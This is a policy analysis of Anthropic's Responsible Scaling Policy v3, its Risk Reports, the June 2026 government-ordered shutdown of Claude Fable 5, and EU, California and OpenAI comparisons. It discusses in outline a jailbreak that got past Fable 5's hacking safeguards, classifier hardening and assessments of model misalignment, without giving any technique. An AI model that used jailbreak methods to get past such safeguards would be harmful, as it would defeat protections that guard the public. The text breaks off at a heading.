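Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already reported on. For each model, Anthropic must describe its test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and state whether it thinks the model has crossed a threshold.

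The new policy is stricter than the old one in one respect, because every report must now cover every public model, although Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group. The old policy left some doubt about checks on older models.

Anthropic must also explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. That wording allows for a negative answer, but Anthropic doesn't promise any specific action if it reaches one. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to withdraw a model from use if it could not make it safe enough. Under the new one, if Anthropic published a negative answer, the main thing that would make it stop selling the model is that continuing would be badly embarrassing.

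Anthropic raises the question of keeping existing models in service only once. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and defends its decision to go ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", it must discuss the benefits, "if any, of continuing to maintain our existing models" or of building stronger ones. It must also compare its abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. Marginal risk analysis means arguing that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

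Between reports, Anthropic commits to either keeping its safeguards as described or tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. It will make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It could therefore weaken a filter in March and report the change in the summer.

The same timetable would apply if a safeguard failed. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March and users find a jailbreak that defeats a released model's biology filters on 10 March, the next report may not appear until 1 September. Anthropic also promises some analyses outside the normal cycle, but only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so a failed filter on an existing model would not require one. Anthropic would presumably repair the filter long before September, since it has kept its programmes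 for finding and fixing jailbreaks, but it has not committed to cutting off access if the repair takes too long. It writes that it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for these weapons, but that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

Some of Anthropic's safety goals should help it notice such failures sooner. It publishes them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run on its biology classifiers between April and September. Anthropic both set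 the goal and judged whether it had met it. If the system works as described, Anthropic should know about more weaknesses in its released models than before, but the goal does not cover what it would do about a weakness it could not repair.

### Who decides

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. Afterwards they share the report and their decisions with the board and the LTBT.

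The board and the LTBT have to approve the report itself only if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role in a decision to move forward". This strengthens oversight of the argument most open to abuse, since version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a careless rival without the LTBT's consent. But Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the executives who draft the case are best placed to present it as minor. It is also unclear whether leaving a released model in service counts as a decision to "move forward".

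Version 3.2 also lets the LTBT request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the LTBT's approval for the choice of reviewers. Even without a request, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Reviewers can disagree publicly but can't order Anthropic to change anything.

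As under version 2.2, the people who can act quickly are the chief executive and the RSO, but they no longer have a rule for when to withdraw a model.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy contains the nearest thing to the old promise. Anthropic sets out three situations in which its rivals' conduct determines its own:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. It may stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
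- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and, again, delay as needed until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but will "not necessarily" delay anything.

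"Delay" more naturally applies to a launch than to a model already in use, which a company would have to suspend or withdraw. Anthropic had an exact term for withdrawal in version 2.2 and dropped it in the same revision that introduced the delays. Some evidence supports a wider reading that includes released models. The commitment for a company in the lead covers a model that Anthropic *has* developed, which may be on the market by then, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic calls its public models "deployed". Containing a risk while still selling the risky model would also make little sense. But if Anthropic adopted the narrower reading, nobody could prove a breach.

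Even the wider reading would leave out the most likely cases, because both promises to delay cover only highly capable models. A model with strong biology skills and broken filters wouldn't qualify unless it could also automate AI research. Anthropic has also dropped cyberattacks from the policy.

Both promises also depend on facts about other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations applies and will have to use its judgement. If one competitor with a highly capable model has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful.

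### The April clarification

After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added two sentences to Appendix A in April 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) states that the commitments don't rule out caution in other circumstances, "such as refraining from training or deploying models". It adds that, even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

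In its log, Anthropic called this a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, explaining that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit. That is true, but critics had complained that Anthropic was no longer required to pause.

For a released model, the added sentence is still more useful than the promises to delay, because "pausing deployment" can naturally mean switching off a service for a while, and the sentence applies to any model and any danger. But Anthropic promised only to strongly consider a pause, and an outsider could hardly ever show that it had failed to do so. Anthropic also did not say what evidence would prompt it to consider a pause.

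### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic defends the new policy as the answer to a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting responsibly on its own. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if Anthropic stopped to build better protections while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would then lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe as a result. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

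In the post announcing the change, Anthropic gave further reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that could persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not tell whether its models had crossed. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It backed a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the trial ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections that Anthropic expected to need later might be beyond any single company. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

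Anthropic says it preferred to be open about the difficulty of meeting its higher safety levels and to change the policy before reaching them. It could instead have defined those levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them.

These are good reasons not to promise to pause all development alone, but weaker reasons to drop the promise to withdraw a released model. That promise applied only to models that needed ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic says in the same post it had put in place on its own and at reasonable cost. Its doubts concerned higher levels. Withdrawing one model for some weeks and offering an older one in its place would not have stopped Anthropic's research, although it would have reduced the revenue that helps pay for that research and sent some customers to rivals. Anthropic could have kept the promise for ASL-3 and dropped only the commitments it thought it could not meet.

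The best defence of removing the duty to withdraw a model is still an argument about incentives. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. A duty to withdraw creates a similar motive, since a company that must pull a popular model when its filters are inadequate has a strong reason to find them adequate. Without the duty, Anthropic can report bad news more freely. However, a policy can also address that temptation by having someone other than the chief executive judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

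### The critics

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more favourable as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause faces scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping the promise credibly warns everyone else. They did not expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger too high and then defended going ahead.

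Williams and Freund worried less than other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old commitment also had an exception, the footnote on less careful rivals. In 2023 the exception had covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund think that many readers nevertheless took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them, so some people now trust its remaining promises less.

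They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind when the time came to honour it. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They note that Anthropic is the only major developer that explains its decisions to proceed in this structured way.

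But they also think Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A narrow duty to withdraw a released model could be another such promise. They point out that most of the new system relies on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. They are unsure whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

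Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks. Five months before the change, Google DeepMind had already removed its provision for putting deployment on hold.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, put the objection more bluntly in October 2026. His list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for included version 3 of the RSP, which he said "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin at length with a list of costly things the company had done, including very strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were real but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The examples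 are fair evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety without a rule that compels it, but none of those Mowshowitz recounts involves withdrawing a model from customers who already had it.

Calvin also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote separately to meet its legal duties, as weaker than the RSP. This separation affects how binding the RSP is, because a regulator looking for a breach would probably start with the documents that address statutes such as California's.

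### What the reports have led to

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 in February 2026. Its log for the following three months records new safety goals and changes to the policy, but no decision to restrict a released model. Claude Fable 5 went out of use in June because of a government order.

Another report followed in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Conclusions like these support keeping models in service. If Anthropic quietly restricted a model between reports, it would have to mention the change in the next report if it considered the change noteworthy.

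METR, an outside group, closely examined one part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to a private version and extensive internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, more than two months after the report. That may be soon enough to improve the next report, but it would have been slow if the review had found a danger in a model that customers were using.

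Anthropic has since changed the threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since April, the test has been whether AI's abilities are improving, or can be expected to improve, at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and double the rate would be about 81-fold (nine times nine). In July, Anthropic added that the pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic had seen over an extended period without much help from AI. Progress that held steady because AI's help offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count.

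METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic had stated in a document dated the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

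The RSP did not require Anthropic to change the service it offered as a result. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include research into better security, closer records of its AI development, more tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. The finding could matter more for Appendix A. If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, it meets one of the two requirements for being "ahead". The other is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, which would be hard to find because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic gives no figure for "soon", so it can decide what counts.

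In a separate filing, Anthropic said it was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In both accounts, Anthropic held back voluntarily, as it had said in April it might, which partly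 answers critics who expected it never to slow down alone. Amodei also called for a law letting regulators block risky releases and internal training, the kind of advocacy that Williams and Freund had found lacking. Because the pause covered future models and customers kept the ones they had, the test of invocation does not apply.

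## June 2026: a government order takes Claude Fable 5 out of use

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. It did so because the US Department of Commerce had forbidden it to give either model to foreigners without a licence, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

### Three days on the market

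Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with the strongest filters it had ever used. It reserved Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, for members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking, and it wanted to sell the model's other abilities without that skill.

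Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. American and British government testers and several private groups attacked the classifiers for thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak.

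According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the launch planned for 9 June, and nobody objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models through its cloud service, notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling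 the administration's response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's leading models, not only Anthropic's. By Friday morning, according to Axios, at least five other companies had also called senior officials.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. its users had lost access.

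### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to its central sentence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It did not order the company to withdraw anything. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, so the requirement covered a Canadian living in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

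The order was formally only a restriction, since Americans could have kept both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Most online services would have the same problem, because the country and credit card details they may hold don't prove citizenship.

Anthropic had vetted every organisation that used Mythos 5, which should have made that model easier to keep available, but it still cut them all off. This was probably because a vetted organisation, such as an American bank, may employ foreign engineers, and Anthropic would not have known who they were. When Commerce later eased the ban on Mythos 5, it explicitly exempted the partners' foreign employees, which fits that explanation.

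The measures a developer can use in an emergency depend on what it has built beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues had listed limiting access to approved users as a milder alternative to shutdown, but a company can do this only if its records already separate the users it wants to keep from those it must exclude. Otherwise, full withdrawal may be the only lawful option it can carry out in an evening.

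Customers saw a notice that both models were unavailable, with an apology and a promise to restore them as soon as possible. The shutdown also covered the copies sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic later had to switch Fable 5 back on. Anthropic's other models all stayed up, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had already been answering the requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. A developer whose product called Fable 5 could presumably switch to Opus 4.8 and accept weaker results. O'Brien and colleagues feared that withdrawing a model could break products thousands of firms had built on it, but few firms can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

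### The government's reasons

The government published little, so its case has to be pieced together from the letter and officials' comments to the press. Press accounts of the letter differ slightly. Bloomberg, whose report the Straits Times carried, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named the risk that the export regulation requires him to find but apparently gave no facts to support it.

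Officials gave the press three further reasons:

- Anthropic would not act on the bypass. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that the company had refused to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A White House official, in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.
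- The model was unusually dangerous. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, so the same weakness elsewhere would not threaten national security.
- Outsiders might already have got in. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

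Anthropic replied to the last of these that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that it blocks its products inside China. Distrust had been building for weeks. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The administration had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

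Jassy's call may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause. If officials were mainly worried about who was using Mythos, a better filter on Fable 5 would not have resolved that concern, and their later terms for lifting the ban do go well beyond the filter.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the order and protested it on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a commercial model released to hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers, because every safeguard in the industry is open to jailbreaks of this limited kind. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is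 transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not follow such a process.

The claim about the industry is well supported. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February after testers found several universal jailbreaks of its monitor, a more serious kind of failure than the one Amazon reported. If any jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, OpenAI should not have released that model.

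The best argument for the government's position is that jailbreaks matter more as models get stronger. Its force here depends on how much of Fable 5's special hacking ability the bypass released, which Anthropic tested. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

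These tests show that the reported results were unremarkable. They can't rule out that a skilled attacker, starting from the same technique, would have got further, which is what officials had to judge on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic was also testing its own product while it was losing sales, although most of the comparison models are public and others could repeat the tests.

Anthropic's handling of the warning is harder to defend. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic's source says the company had only 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Whichever account is fairer, temporarily pausing hacking-related requests while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running would have been a natural middle course. None of the published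 accounts mentions either side proposing this.

### The return on 1 July

Talks between Anthropic's engineers and the Commerce Department ended on 16 June without a deal and then resumed. The government lifted the ban in stages, and Mythos 5 returned first because it had few users and they were known.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to vetted partners |
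| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce exempts listed partners; some US organisations regain it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, with a new classifier | Back for a set of US organisations, with other partners to follow |

In the 26 June letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he ended the controls on both models and announced in a post, reproduced in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He was by then in a position to approve the release of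 an AI model, although US law did not require his approval.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government to train a better classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is told. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think so highly of the old safeguards, the technical case for keeping the model offline for two and a half weeks was weak.

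*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) refers to this arrangement.

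Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to wreck power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports day and night. These commitments are more specific than anything in the RSP about a safeguard that fails after release. But Anthropic does not say whether the mitigations could include taking the model down, and confirming severity can take time while an attack is going on.

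Some social-media users made unconfirmed claims that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 a second time in July. Anthropic posted notices of one suspension and one redeployment at the top of its launch announcement. A pricing change may have caused the confusion. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it by use, but Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, records that it decided in mid-July to keep the model in the more expensive plans. The original plan would have ended a discount for subscribers, but the model itself stayed on sale.

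### Why the RSP played no part

The suspension belongs in class (c) on the test of invocation. Anthropic said on the day that it was disabling the models to comply with the directive, and it gave the same reason when it brought them back. It did not attribute the decision to the RSP. The new classifier also belongs in class (c), because Anthropic tightened a filter to deal with a danger that its policy no longer covered, after the government had already forced the model offline.

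Version 3.3 of the RSP, in force since 26 May, would have required almost nothing. The February rewrite had left out cyberattacks, so a failure of the hacking filters crossed no threshold and broke no commitment. The company would have had to cover Fable 5 in its next Risk Report, like every other public model. A sentence added in April required it only to consider a pause, and it evidently did so and decided against one. The older promise to de-deploy would not have applied either, because hacking skills did not trigger it.

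Version 3 of the RSP has no rule on redeploying a model. The Commerce Department set the terms for the model's return, and government testers examined the repair before customers regained access. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted outsiders to test a withdrawn model before its return, so the government's improvised process came closer to their standard than the company's written policy did.

### Whether Commerce had the power

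The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions written for other purposes, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

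Neither fits a model that customers use over the internet. Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology, which it had never done. A rule of January 2025 had extended controls to the weights of advanced models, but the administration did not enforce it, and Fable 5's customers never received any weights. Commerce also had to treat a customer's remote access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power over remote access that it assumed it already had when it wrote the letter.

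An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the military intelligence regulation applies to a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country. The essay also mentions a possible defence for Anthropic, because the export rules exempt some software that is already widely available. Six days after the order, members of Congress asked the department whether it had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

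Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The case was still open when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. It was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and so had strong reasons to avoid a long fight with its own government.

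The weakness of the legal case made little difference that night, because an order takes a model offline within hours even if a court might strike it down months later. A company that ignores the order risks prosecution. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the underlying problem to the law's idea of an export as something that crosses a border. Anthropic's weights stay on servers under its control while people around the world use the model's capabilities.

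### The European Union's power to order a recall

European Union lawmakers wrote the AI Act with released models in mind. Article 93 allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that the provider of a general-purpose model bring it into line with the Act, add safeguards against a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to the most capable of them, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

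The Act's terms differ from those developers use. Its definitions, which cover AI systems in general, use "withdrawal" for stopping a product from reaching new buyers and "recall" for getting it back from those who have it or disabling it. Anthropic's removal of Fable 5 would therefore count as a recall under the Act. If the Commission asked only for withdrawal, existing customers might keep their access. Anthropic planned for something similar in 2023, when it promised to stop supplying a suspect model to new customers while it investigated.

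Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with such a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Under the Act, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This resembles the bargain Anthropic reached with Lutnick, but with a published procedure. The Act also borrows a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before authorities act, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had on 12 June. Authorities can skip that step in an emergency.

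This makes the European power fairer and slower, so it suits a model whose safeguards weaken over months better than one that attackers are already using. The Commission will also usually know less than the developer. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and receive warnings from a panel of independent scientists, but all of that takes time.

The Commission could not have used Article 93 against Fable 5 in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have ordered any released model off the market since then.

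### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states what providers of the most capable models must achieve, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how they can achieve it. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set in advance the level of systemic risk it will accept and to go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take appropriate measures, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary".

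Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code commits Anthropic more firmly than the company's own policy, the RSP. By signing the Code, Anthropic accepted a European version of the duty to de-deploy before it deleted that duty from the RSP. The Code also requires signatories to always assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, so it covered Fable 5's hacking skills when the RSP did not. The Code fills the same gap for Google and OpenAI.

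But the signatory still sets the limit and judges whether its model is within it. Anthropic thought Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new, so under the Code it could have kept selling Fable 5. It would have had to update its report to the AI Office only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety was materially undermined. The Code's advantage is that a regulator receives the signatory's reasoning and can challenge it, if necessary under Article 93.

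Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it, or stops following it, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Code alone.

### California's penalty for breaking a promise

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The act requires large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. Under the act, the state does not decide when a model is too dangerous to sell, and nobody can order one withdrawn.

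A promise to withdraw a model could therefore become enforceable in California because a company published it. If a framework makes no such promise, a developer can keep a dangerous model in service without violating the framework, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days.

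The act added little legal force to Anthropic's promise to de-deploy, because the two overlapped for only eight weeks, between 1 January and 24 February 2026. A prosecutor would also have had to argue that the RSP, and not only the Frontier Compliance Framework, counted as the company's statutory framework. The RSP might still matter because the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

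The fine is too small to be much of a threat. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single penalty would cost it less than pulling a popular model for one afternoon. The publicity from a lawsuit, and the internal documents it might bring out, would hurt the company more than the fine.

The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and these reports could expose a problem with a released model. Developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophe that the model helped cause. A jailbreak that led to no harm, such as the one Amazon found, would not normally qualify.

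The attorney general is not publicly known to have used the act against a released model. A first case would probably depend on the developer's wording. A court would have to decide whether a company may determine what its own published rule means, as OpenAI did with its misalignment safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The vaguer the rule, the more likely the company would be to win.

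## July to December 2026: OpenAI pauses models and rewrites its framework

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in the second half of 2026 and reserved the strongest hacking abilities of two new models for small groups of vetted users. None of these decisions took a model away from customers who already had it. When OpenAI cited the Preparedness Framework as its reason, the model was still in development or just going on sale.

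| Disclosed (2026) | Model and stage | What OpenAI stopped or limited | Framework given as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Long-horizon model, internal deployment | Staff access, later restored in part | No |
| 7 August | Astra, in development | Internal work that fell short of new security controls | Yes |
| 18 August | Latest models, in research | Two weeks of training; the largest planned run until 28 August | In part |
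| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra, about to be released | Advanced cybersecurity functions, for all but a few testers | Yes |
| September | Most capable models, in research | Training, evaluation and inference with tools | Not in the published accounts |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra, unreleased | The public release planned for October | No |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, newly released | Access, for all but selected vetted customers | OpenAI rated it Critical under the framework |

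### A model that only staff were using

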